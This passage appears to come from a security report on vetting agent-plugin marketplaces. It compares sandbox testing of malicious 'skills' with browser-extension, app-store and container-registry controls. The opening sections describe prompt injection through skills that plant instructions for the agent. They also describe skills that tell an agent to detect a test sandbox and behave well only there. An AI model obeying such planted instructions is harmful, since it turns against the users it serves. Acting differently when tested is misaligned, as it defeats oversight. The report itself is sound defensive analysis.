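In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. These skills did no harm during the test, but they might with a more obedient model. Caution that protects users therefore makes malicious skills harder to detect in testing. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in the sandbox.

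Test runs can also miss dormant triggers, such as the project named "payroll", and content that changes after the test, such as the web page behind AIR's test skill.

A sandbox also differs from a user's computer. It may have no email account, API key or company network for the skill to misuse, and it may run a different operating system. Some of the real skills did nothing in the SkillDetonate tests because the server they depended on no longer existed. An attacker can exploit these differences on purpose. A skill can tell the agent to look for signs of a test and behave well if it finds any, and the operator of a remote server can send harmless replies to a tester's known network address. (Google's Bouncer, which tested Android apps, had the same weakness.)

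Testers can make the sandbox more realistic, imitate outside services and repeat the test with different requests. These steps make attacks harder to hide, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever do harm.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a marketplace has 50,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious. The 1% is an assumption, chosen from within the wide range of published counts. If the marketplace's test performs like SkillDetonate, with a detection rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the results are:

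| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 435 | 65 | 500 |
| Harmless | 990 | 48,510 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 48,575 | 50,000 |

Only 435 of the 1,425 alarms are right, or about 31%. The test is wrong about just 2% of the harmless skills, but there are 99 times as many harmless skills as malicious ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

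$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on $p$. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found in their January 2026 survey, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. At the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub in early February 2026, 86% would be correct. The false alarm rate matters just as much. Three false alarms in 150 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 5.7%, so if 1% of skills were malicious, the share of correct alarms could be between 13% and 56%.

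Benchmarks can make a tool look much more reliable than it would be in actual use, because they contain so many malicious skills. In BIV's benchmark, 45% of the skills were malicious and 97% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of skills were malicious, and its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 30% of its alarms would be right. At that same 1%, SkillGate would catch only 77% of the malicious skills, but 41% of its alarms would be right because it flags fewer harmless skills.

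### Human reviewers and "verified" labels

If the marketplace in the example automatically blocked every flagged skill, it would block 990 harmless ones. To avoid that, people would have to review all 1,425 flagged skills. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 710 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. About two of every three flagged skills would be harmless, so reviewers might start dismissing alarms too quickly. A record showing that a skill opened an SSH key and contacted an unknown host would let them decide much faster than a risk score alone.

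Adding more tools doesn't necessarily reduce the work of checking. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for ordinary software packages with detectors for prompt injection. When a warning from either tool could flag a skill, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to give a warning, the pairs with almost no false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

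If the marketplace labelled every skill that passed as "verified", 65 of the 48,575 labelled skills would be malicious. That is about 1 in 750, down from 1 in 100 before the test. But the label might encourage users to give these skills more access or stop checking them.

Attackers can also keep submitting malicious skills. If each has a 13% chance of passing and the results are independent, an attacker who submits ten has a 75% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting resubmissions and reviewing everything else from an account after one confirmed attack would make this harder.

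A more accurate label would read "No malicious behaviour observed in version 1.5" and link to the signed test report. The marketplace would also retest the skill from time to time, even if its files had not changed.

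## What browsers tried with extensions

Browser makers have dealt with other people's add-ons since the 1990s, and they have tried permissions, compulsory signing and review on a far larger scale than any agent marketplace. The modern kind of add-on is the extension, a small program, usually in JavaScript, that blocks advertisements, checks grammar or adds some other feature. The Chrome Web Store, Google's catalogue for its Chrome browser, held 124,094 of them in February 2023, according to Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*

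### From native plug-ins to permissions

Early browser add-ons were native programs that used the Netscape Plug-in API (NPAPI), which let Java, Silverlight and similar software run inside web pages. An NPAPI plug-in normally ran with the user's permissions, as a local MCP server does today. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) announced that Chrome would phase out NPAPI because it had become a leading cause of crashes and security incidents.

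Google waited for people to stop using the plug-ins. Chromium Blog's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014) shows monthly use of Google Earth's plug-in falling from 9.1% to 0.1% in about a year, but Silverlight's only from 15% to 11%. In the meantime, Chrome blocked plug-ins unless the user allowed them on a particular site. It removed NPAPI in September 2015.

Firefox's extensions had the same weakness. They could read and write any of the user's files and start other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) analysed 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than full access and 76% used more powerful functions than their task required. For example, an extension that only needs to save its settings might use a general function that can write to any file. The browser then can't remove the extra access without breaking the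 extension.

Google adopted their design for Chrome. It splits an extension into parts:

1. A content script reads and changes web pages. It can do little else except send messages to the core.
2. The core uses the browser's own functions, such as bookmarks, but doesn't touch web pages directly.
3. The content script runs in an "isolated world". As Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains, it sees the same page as the website's code, but the two can't reach each other's JavaScript objects.
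4. A file named `manifest.json` lists the browser functions and websites that the core may use. The browser enforces the list.

Suppose a coupon extension has permission to contact only `coupons.example`, and a hostile shopping site takes over the extension's core through a bug. The attacker can send requests to `coupons.example` but can't read the user's bookmarks, because the manifest doesn't list that permission and the attacker can't add it.

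To test the design, Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed 100 extensions by hand in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012) and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Only three extensions had a flaw in a content script, so the isolated worlds worked well. Permissions significantly reduced the severity of half the flaws in the cores. The split between content script and core was less reliable, because developers had undone its benefits in 38% of the extensions, sometimes by accident.

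In 31 extensions, at least one flaw came from neglecting two simple precautions, one of which was to use an encrypted connection where available. Carlini and colleagues concluded that protections must be compulsory if most developers aren't security experts. They calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities, and Google began to adopt such bans.

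Both studies concerned honest extensions with bugs. Carlini and colleagues deliberately left out malicious ones, which they said required completely different tactics.

### Mandatory signing at Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, turned to signing because of adware. Installers for other software were adding extensions that changed the user's home page or inserted advertisements. Mozilla could remotely disable a bad extension it knew about, but most came from outside its catalogue, and their makers kept finding ways to avoid detection. Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) estimated that many tens of millions of users had extensions installed without their informed consent.

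Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015) set out a plan for the ordinary release of Firefox to refuse any extension that Mozilla hadn't signed. Developers could still distribute extensions from their own websites, but would first have to upload each one for an automated check. If an extension failed, its developer could ask for a human reviewer. Mozilla's signature shows that the file passed Mozilla's check, whereas a publisher's code signature shows only who approved the file.

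Mozilla rejected two proposals to relax its signing requirement. Developers asked for a setting to turn it off, but Mozilla replied that adware could change any setting stored on the user's computer and claim that the user had agreed. The same objection applies to an agent client that keeps its signature policy in a file that plugins can edit. Developers also asked to sign with their own certificates. Mozilla said it would then be unable to scan the code and could act against a malicious developer only through contracts and courts.

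The announcement drew 364 comments, many of them hostile. Some people had written extensions for their own use and didn't want to submit them for review. Others said that Mozilla already took too long to review updates, or feared that it would start to reject extensions on subjective grounds. Mozilla offered them special builds of Firefox without the signature check, which let developers run unsigned extensions while making it hard for adware to exploit that option.

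Mozilla later wrote that malicious extensions had been a serious problem before the requirement. It gave no figures for the period afterwards, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### The certificate that expired

On 4 May 2019, Firefox began disabling nearly all of its users' extensions because a certificate had expired. Every extension signed through that certificate stopped passing Firefox's signature check.

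Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the chain of certificates. Firefox contains a root certificate, whose key Mozilla keeps offline. The root signs an intermediate certificate every few years, and the intermediate signs a separate certificate for each extension. Almost all of the more than 15,000 extensions depended on one intermediate. Firefox rechecks extensions about once a day, at different times for different users, so users lost their extensions gradually during the outage. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, about 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had extensions.

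The problem lay in which date Firefox checked. Let $t$ be the current time, $t_{\text{sign}}$ the time of signing and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the certificate's expiry date. Firefox required

$$t < t_{\text{exp}}$$

for the intermediate certificate. Windows, with its timestamped signatures, in effect requires only

$$t_{\text{sign}} < t_{\text{exp}}$$

The second rule would have kept the extensions working. It needs a trustworthy record of the signing time, because otherwise a thief with an old key could sign malware and backdate the signature.

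Mozilla knew that the certificate was about to expire and had already generated a replacement. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the teams running the signing service believed that Firefox ignored certificate dates. The teams responsible for the check in Firefox knew that it ignored the dates on individual extensions' certificates, but may not have realised that it still checked those on the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested what would happen when the certificate expired. Saint-Andre and Miller also report that the Firefox team had no shared view of why it signed extensions.

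The repair went as follows:

1. Mozilla stopped signing new extensions and sent out a change that suppressed further checks, to protect users whose extensions still worked.
2. An engineer drove to the secure site that held the root key.
3. Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that the existing signatures remained valid.
4. It put the new certificate in a special extension, signed that extension with it, and sent it to users through a system built for research studies.

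The fix began to go out in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. It didn't reach Firefox on Android, some older versions, or users who had switched off Firefox's studies. Some users also lost their extensions' stored data. Keeping the root key offline protects it from theft, but it also slowed the recovery.

Saint-Andre and Miller recommended tracking every expiry date, testing Firefox with its clock set forward, and separating urgent updates from data collection. They also warned that the new certificate would expire in 2025. Mozilla's root certificate expired in March of that year, but this time Mozilla had already shipped a new one and warned people on old versions to update or risk losing their extensions.

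An agent marketplace that required signing would run the same risk. If one of its certificates expired, a client could lose every plugin in a day, including any that guard against attacks.

### No code from outside the package

Until recently, a Chrome extension could pass review with harmless files and later load a script from its publisher's server. In December 2020, Google announced Manifest V3, a new version of the extension platform that forbids remotely hosted code (Chromium Blog, 2020). Google said attackers were using such code to evade its malware detection, and promised faster reviews once all of an extension's code was in the package.

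The rule in Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* is broader than a ban on downloading scripts. A reviewer must be able to work out everything an extension does from the submitted code, and anything it fetches may contain data but no logic:

| An extension may fetch | An extension may not fetch |
|---|---|
| images | a script to run |
| the user's synchronised account data | text that it then executes as code |
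| a settings file that switches built-in features on or off | commands for an interpreter inside the extension, "even if those commands are fetched as data" |

The last prohibition is the closest precedent for skills that send an agent to outside instructions, because an agent is in effect an interpreter for written commands. AIR's test skill pointed to a web page that AIR later changed. The skill contained no remote code in the ordinary sense, but Google's wording would cover it.

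The rule is harder to apply to agents, because a language model can't reliably separate data from commands the way a browser separates an image from a script. A marketplace could more easily copy another part of Google's policy, which lets Google reject an extension if reviewers can't determine its full functionality. Publishers would then be responsible for making their plugins understandable.

Google allows a few exceptions and makes the main ones visible to the user. Programs that manage a user's own scripts can run them, but only after the user turns on developer mode. An extension can also run remote code through Chrome's debugging tools, and Chrome shows a warning bar the whole time.

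The ban on remotely hosted code creates work for honest developers. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* explains that they must bundle every library and remove remote code even from parts of a library they never use. If a library's maintainer doesn't fix it, developers have to patch or replace the library themselves. The ban also covers Google's own software, and some developers had to alter its Firebase login library to comply. *Extension Rejected for “Remotely-Hosted Code”* (Ravuri, 2025) describes a rejection after a minor update that, according to the developer, added no external scripts.

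Manifest V3 also restricted other functions, including how ad blockers intercept requests. A digital rights group quoted in TechRadar's *Google Chrome is cracking down on extensions* said Manifest V3 would hurt innovation and reduce what extensions could do. Because it combined popular and unpopular changes, opposition to Manifest V3 doesn't necessarily show opposition to the remote-code rule. The change took years. Almost 62% of extensions still used the old format in July 2023, and Google had postponed its deadline several times.

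### How long malicious extensions stayed

Hsu and colleagues collected records of 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. Google removed them an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, had gone 8.5 years without an update before Google found malware in it.

The paper calls these times a lower bound because an extension could have been malicious before its last update. But some extensions could have turned malicious after their last update, through remotely hosted code. In those cases, the 380-day figure overstates how long users were at risk. It still shows that passing review once was little evidence that an extension would be safe for the following year.

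The record was worse for vulnerable extensions. Researchers identified 184 in 2021, and half were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. The vulnerable versions stayed in the store for an average of 1,248 days, compared with 1,152 for ordinary extensions, so disclosing the flaws seems to have had little effect.

The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, counting a person with two such extensions twice. Google says that less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024 included malware, according to TechSpot. Both figures can be true, because the first adds up users over nearly three years and the second is a share of one year's installations. Neither includes malware that Google never found. With more than 1.6 billion active users across all extensions, even a rate well below 1% can mean millions of people.

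Users didn't notice the danger. Among extensions with any ratings, the malicious ones had a median score of 4.997 out of 5.

The permissions an extension requested gave some warning that it was malicious. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, compared with one for ordinary extensions. They seldom asked for access to all websites, which triggers a more thorough review. Many instead listed Google's addresses one by one, and a quarter named 198 or more. Hsu and colleagues suspect that this was meant to avoid the more thorough review.

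Google also missed easy opportunities to follow up on its removals. Nine screenshot extensions had the same background script, yet Google removed three of them weeks apart for policy violations, although none had changed in the meantime. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. An agent marketplace could easily search for copies whenever it confirms that a plugin is malicious.

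### Hijacked and converted extensions

In December 2024, attackers took over an extension from Cyberhaven, a company that sells data protection. Cyberhaven (2024) describes how:

1. An employee received an email that claimed to come from Google and threatened the extension's removal from the store.
2. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee authorised an application named "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee's account had two-factor protection, but Google showed no such prompt for this step.
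3. The application gave the attackers permission to publish. They added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4.
4. The new version passed the store's security review on 24 December, and the store distributed it to some of Cyberhaven's customers.
5. The extension downloaded a configuration file that told it which website to target and where to send the data. In the cases Cyberhaven examined, it stole Facebook access tokens and advertising account details.

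Neowin reports that the Cyberhaven compromise was discovered late on 25 December. It was part of a wider campaign that, according to the security company SOCRadar, affected at least 36 extensions and about 2.6 million users.

Signing didn't help, because the Chrome Web Store signs what it accepts from a publisher's account. The rule against remote code did little either, because the logic for stealing data was in the package, where a reviewer could have found it. Only the target came from outside, as data.

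Google has since added an option called verified uploads. A publisher registers a public key, and the store then rejects any upload not signed with the matching private key. This would have stopped version 24.10.4, unless the attackers had also been able to get the private key or replace the registered public key. But publishers have to opt in, and the 2012 study suggests that many won't.

Other attackers were the rightful publishers. Koi, the company that audited ClawHub, reported in December 2025 on a group it named ShadyPanda. The group had run useful extensions for years, then turned five of them into backdoors through ordinary updates in 2024. These five fetched and ran new JavaScript every hour, a practice that Manifest V3 was meant to end. Koi counted 4.3 million users across all the group's extensions in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. At least one of the group's extensions had carried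 Google's badges for recommended and verified extensions. All of these updates reached users through the official stores, with valid signatures.

A publisher can also sell an extension. The developer of The Great Suspender, which had about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer in 2020, and Google removed it for malware in February 2021.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

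Agent plugins closely resemble browser extensions in how attackers can exploit updates and publisher accounts. The ShadyPanda extensions followed the same course as postmark-mcp, and the Cyberhaven attack would work on any marketplace that accepts whatever an authorised account uploads. Browsers already required signing and review when these attacks happened, so a plugin marketplace shouldn't expect those two measures alone to prevent similar ones. It would also need careful review of updates and fast revocation.

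The comparison is weaker for confinement. Browsers replaced native plug-ins with extensions that run inside the browser, where every sensitive action goes through a function that the browser controls. Agent clients still run plugins as native programs, and many of these plugins would lose much of their purpose if they couldn't start other tools on the user's computer.

The permission model fails altogether for written instructions. If an extension without the bookmarks permission tries to read the user's bookmarks, the browser blocks it, regardless of the extension's description. But a skill with no access to the user's email can include an instruction to send a message, and the agent may follow it.

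## What mobile app stores tried

Apple and Google confined phone apps from the start, so they never had to replace a generation of native plug-ins as browser makers did. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google followed in October with Android Market, now Google Play. Suppose a publisher releases a weather app that shows the local forecast. Today the mechanisms combine like this:

1. The publisher signs the app. Neither iOS nor Android installs an unsigned one.
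2. The store reviews the app, then lists or rejects it.
3. The phone checks the signature and installs the app in its own sandbox. On Android, each app normally gets a separate Linux user account, so the kernel keeps it out of other apps' private files just as it would keep one person out of another's.
4. When the app first asks for the user's location, the operating system shows a prompt that the app can't alter. The user can refuse and still keep the app.
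5. If the app turns out to be malicious, the store deletes the listing, and Apple or Google can also disable or delete installed copies.

Google and Apple have both disabled apps already installed on people's phones, a power most agent marketplaces lack. In March 2011, Google remotely deleted apps containing the DroidDream malware from users' phones. In January 2019, Apple revoked Facebook's certificate for internal apps, and those apps stopped opening on employees' iPhones.

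### Apple's certificates and Android's self-signed keys

Apple is the certificate authority for iOS and issues certificates to publishers who prove their identity and pay an annual fee. iOS also checks code when loading it into memory, so an ordinary app can't download new machine code and run it.

On Android, publishers create their own keys and sign their own certificates, in which they can enter any name. The phone uses the key to recognise updates. If $k_{\text{installed}}$ is the key behind the installed app and $k_{\text{new}}$ the key behind an update, Android normally requires

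$$k_{\text{new}} = k_{\text{installed}}$$

Suppose a criminal copies a bank's app, adds code that steals passwords and signs the result with a new key. A phone that already has the real app rejects the copy as an update, but one without it accepts the copy because it has no earlier key to compare.

| Situation | Apple's certificate | Android's self-signed key |
|---|---|---|
| a new publisher releases an app | Apple has checked who they are | the key says nothing reliable about who they are |
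| a stranger offers an altered update | the phone rejects it | the phone rejects it |
| the publisher loses the key | Apple issues a new certificate | the publisher can't update the app |

Google has since reduced the risk in the last row. Since August 2021, new apps on Google Play have had to use a service in which Google holds the key that phones check, and the publisher signs uploads with a separate, replaceable key. But a thief with full control of the publisher's account can also ask Google to replace the upload key.

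### XcodeGhost

In September 2015, many iOS developers unknowingly signed malware. Somebody had added a malicious file to installers for Xcode, Apple's official program for building apps, and uploaded them to a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Developers in China often used such copies because downloads from Apple were slow. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode* explains that the malware used Xcode's default search paths to get into the apps that developers built. Their source code stayed clean, so rereading it would not have revealed the malware. They signed the apps with genuine certificates, and Apple's reviewers approved them.

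Palo Alto Networks soon counted more than 39 infected apps, including versions of the messaging app WeChat and the taxi app Didi, and estimated that they might affect hundreds of millions of users. Chinese state media reported more than 300 infected apps. Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) cited calculations that put the number at nearly 3,500, but added that the malware couldn't steal passwords through fake prompts in its existing form. XcodeGhost therefore probably did little harm for the number of people it reached.

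Apple began removing the apps on 18 September and told developers to rebuild them with the official Xcode. Developers could have avoided the problem by checking Apple's signature on their copy of Xcode. A build service with a clean copy would also have helped, but one with an infected copy would have produced an infected app along with an accurate provenance record naming the right source code.

### Who reads permission requests

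Until 2015, Android showed an app's list of permissions at installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others using their phones in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory group looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. In the online survey, 17.5% said they looked at permissions, and only 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

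Android 6.0, released in October 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions at the time of use, as iPhones already did. A request for the microphone makes more sense when the user has just pressed a record button than in a long list before the app has opened. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app.

*Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their responses to the new prompts immediately after they made them. Participants accepted 84% of requests, refusing the microphone most often (23%) and the calendar least often (10%). They said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. These results suggest that people make real choices when a prompt concerns something they are doing. Most requests may have been reasonable, so the high acceptance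 rate doesn't prove carelessness. The study can't be compared directly with the one from 2012, which measured attention.

Asking once has its own weakness, because the phone keeps applying the answer after circumstances change. A user who lets a map app see their location during a drive may not want it to check at night. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, used data from 131 people to train a program that took such circumstances into account. It predicted 96.8% of their decisions correctly, with about a quarter as many errors as the usual method of asking at first use.

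Phones can also let an app use photos without a separate permission request. The operating system opens its own photo picker, and the app receives only the pictures the user selects. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because choosing a file also grants access to it.

Neither system normally prompts the user before an app uses the internet, so an app with permission to read contacts can send them to any server. AgentBound's list of approved hosts is a stricter control.

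### Bouncer

Google announced Bouncer in February 2012. It ran each app submitted to Android Market on a simulated phone on Google's servers and looked for malicious behaviour. Google said potentially malicious downloads fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, when Bouncer was already in use. The figure covers only downloads Google recognised as potentially malicious.

In June 2012, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller demonstrated how an app could recognise Bouncer. They submitted an app that gave them a remote command line on the simulated phone and used it to inspect the phone. The simulated phones shared one Google account, with a single contact and two photos, one of a cat and one of Lady Gaga. A malicious app could check for these signs and do nothing harmful until it ran on a real user's phone.

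Google could easily change the photos, but an attacker could look for other signs, such as the simulated hardware or Google's network addresses. Google now says that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app and repeats checks after publication. Rechecking helps against an app that changes later, but the number of checks is little evidence of how well they work against an app that can tell it is being watched.

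### Jekyll

A 2013 experiment got past Apple's review by hiding how the parts of an app could fit together. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Jekyll on iOS*, wrote an app whose code all passed review and carried a valid signature, but which they could later make misbehave:

1. They deliberately included a memory bug that an outsider could exploit. They also included pieces of code that were harmless separately but useful for an attack.
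2. Apple's reviewers saw only the app's normal behaviour and approved it.
3. After installation, the researchers sent the app data that triggered the bug.
4. The bug let them run the existing pieces of code in a new order.

For example, an approved app might have one function that displays contacts and another that sends game scores to a server. An attacker who can rearrange the order in which its code runs could make the app read the contacts and send them to a server. iOS blocks newly downloaded machine code, but it would not block this attack, because every instruction is already in the signed app.

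The app could secretly post tweets, take photos and send emails and text messages despite the iOS sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jekyll Malware Turns Benign Apple iOS Apps into Evildoers* reports that the researchers attacked only a controlled group of devices. Virus Bulletin's *Greetz from academe* (2014) reports that they withdrew the app from the store as soon as they had downloaded it, confirmed that nobody else had done so, and told Apple months before publishing. Apple said it had changed iOS in response, so the same attacks may no longer work.

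AIR's test skill also turned harmful without any change to its files, but it needed only an ordinary web page.

Criminals use simpler methods to change apps after review. Apple says in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that it removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had passed as ordinary games or tools and then changed to commit fraud.

### What the yearly figures count

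Apple and Google publish large enforcement figures every year. The latest are for 2025:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or blocked | 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions (23%) | over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |

The most common reason for the 2 million rejections was "performance", a category that includes crashes and incomplete apps. It accounted for 1,354,418 rejections, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple cited its safety rules in 151,159 cases, and even those rules mostly concern things like offensive content. It later approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected. Apple's announcement nevertheless presents the rejections as action against malicious software.

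The developer accounts are more relevant, since Apple closed 192,702 of the 193,035 accounts for fraud. Developers appealed 10,127 closures, and Apple restored 499 accounts, about 5% of those appealed. This doesn't show how many closures were mistaken, because most developers didn't appeal and Apple judged the appeals itself.

Google's totals have fallen. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives the earlier figures:

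| Year | Apps blocked | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | over 80,000 |

Google credits its protections with discouraging attackers. That may be right, but the totals would also fall if Google missed more bad apps. They could fall, too, because Google now offers checks that let developers correct mistakes before they submit an app.

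Neither company can count the malicious apps it missed, so the totals don't give a detection rate. If all 1.75 million apps that Google blocked were malicious, its detection rate would be 99.9% if it missed 1,750 malicious apps and 50% if it missed 1.75 million. Apple's 59,000 altered apps come closest to a count of failures, since all of them had passed review, but they include only those that Apple later caught.

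### Android developer verification

Google is adding the identity check that Android's self-signed keys lack. It announced the plan in August 2025 and opened registration to all developers in March 2026. A developer who wants wide distribution outside Google Play has to provide government identification, pay $25, list the app's package name (its unique identifier on Android) and prove control of the key that signs the app. A new system service on the phone checks whether an app is registered before allowing a normal installation.

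The rule applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Google's main argument for checking developers' identities is that anonymous criminals return under new names after each ban. Google also says that in 2025 its scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. That figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed, and criminals can produce thousands of slightly different copies of one app. Still, an identity check would make a banned account harder to replace. It wouldn't have stopped XcodeGhost, which infected apps from legitimate companies that had valid certificates.

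F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, says Google's developer verification rule would end the project in its present form. Its catalogue has about 4,600 apps, according to Hauck's *Wenn Google bestimmt, was auf dem Handy installiert werden darf*. F-Droid compiles most of them from public source code and signs them with its own keys. *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, from It's FOSS, explains that F-Droid can't compel volunteers to give Google their identities, but registering the apps itself would give it exclusive control of package names that belong to other people. Rebuilding apps from source protects users if a developer's build tools are infected, and users would lose that protection if F-Droid closed.

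Others object to Google's power over software it doesn't distribute. Almost 40 organisations signed an open letter in February 2026 asking Google to withdraw the requirement. One of them, the Software Freedom Conservancy, argued in *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) that registering legal names invades developers' privacy and can endanger them. By November, a petition had more than 318,500 signatures, according to Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS*.

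Google has made several concessions without giving up the rule:

- **A narrower start.** Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* originally said that from September 2026 the rule would cover any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, limited the first phase to seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. It took effect on 30 September, as Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reported.
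- **Free accounts for hobbyists.** Students and hobbyists can share apps without a fee or government identification. Google first limited them to 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50.
- **A way around the check.** Users can still install unregistered apps from a computer with Android's developer tools, or through what Google calls the advanced flow.

*Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* describes the advanced flow for installing apps from unverified developers. The user turns on the phone's developer settings, allows these apps, answers questions meant to detect coercion and waits 24 hours. The delay is a sensible defence against a scammer who keeps a victim on the phone and urges them to install an app at once. Critics object that Google delivers the advanced flow through its Play services, so it can change or remove the flow without updating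 Android.

Techlore's *Google Is Closing Android. 37 Orgs Are Fighting Back* is right to reject the claim that Google backed down. The rule will extend to all countries from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and reaching every source of apps over the following months, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. But a few popular apps make up a large share of installs, so that figure doesn't reflect much of the effect on small projects.

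### What publishers pay

Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once. Time can be a bigger obstacle. Cybernews' *Android developers outraged* reports that anyone who opened a personal Google Play account after 13 November 2023 must find at least 12 people to test an app for 14 days in a row before applying to publish it. That is a lot of work for a simple app like a free calculator, and it would be for a small agent skill too.

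Review also adds delay. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours, while Google warns that some reviews take seven days or longer. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, so an agent marketplace would need a large budget to match Apple's speed or staffing.

Apple and Google have traditionally paid for their stores through a commission on digital sales. The standard rate was 30%, and both introduced a 15% rate for smaller sales in 2021. Rates now vary by country because of lawsuits and new laws. The commission brings in much more than review costs. In a 2021 ruling in Epic Games' case against Apple, the judge accepted evidence that the App Store's operating margin was above 75%. Most agent plugins are free, so a marketplace would have to pay for review another way.

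### Why an agent is harder to control than an app

An app's code is largely fixed when a reviewer sees it. Wang and colleagues had to plant a memory bug and exploit it remotely to make approved code run in an unapproved order. An agent, by contrast, chooses a new order of actions for each request, and a skill's author can influence that choice with one sentence. A reviewer can inspect the sentence but can't check every action a model might later take because of it.

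Phone permissions also depend on knowing which app is making a request. The phone can name the weather app when it prompts the user for location access, because the request comes from that app's own sandbox. With an agent, the client often can't tell which skill is behind a request. Prompts are also timed worse for agents. A phone prompt usually follows something the user has just done, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls after a single user request, some while the user is away.

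Local MCP servers are much more like apps because each runs as a separate process. A client could ask for permissions under the server's name and let the user pick the individual files it can access, but neither step would limit what the agent sends to the server.

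## What container and package registries tried

Package and container registries resemble agent marketplaces more than app stores do, because almost anyone can publish and most releases reach users without human review. A package registry, such as npm or PyPI, distributes code that programmers build into their own software. A container registry, the best known being Docker Hub, distributes images. An image holds a program with the libraries and settings it needs, and a computer starts a container from it.

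### Tags and digests

Users can request an image by tag or by digest. If the deployment assistant's server came as an image, the two requests would look like this:

| Request | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| `deploy-server:1.5` | whatever the publisher last labelled 1.5 |
| `deploy-server@sha256:7c1e...` | one fixed set of bytes, or an error |

An image consists of a settings file $c$ and several layers of files, $L_1, \dots, L_n$. A short list $m$ records their digests, and the digest of that list, $d$, identifies the whole image:

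$$m = (H(c), H(L_1), \dots, H(L_n)), \qquad d = H(m)$$

A client that requests an image by digest $d$ checks the list against $d$, then checks the settings and each layer against the list. This takes publishers almost no extra work, because the standard tools already compute digests for every image. Users, however, have to change the digest to receive a security fix. Docker also points out that a digest doesn't prove who published the image.

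### Docker Content Trust

Docker Content Trust, introduced in 2015, added the publisher's identity. It was built on TUF and worked as follows:

1. The publisher signed a record linking a tag to a digest, and a separate server called Notary stored the record.
2. The user turned on checking with the setting `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1`.
3. When the user requested a tag, the client fetched the record from Notary and checked its signatures and expiry date.
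4. The client then downloaded the image by the signed digest, or refused if it found no valid record.

Few people took the second step. An ordinary download didn't contact Notary, and by July 2025, according to Docker, under 0.05% of downloads used Content Trust. Users had little reason to turn on a check that would reject most images, and because so few did, publishers gained little by signing.

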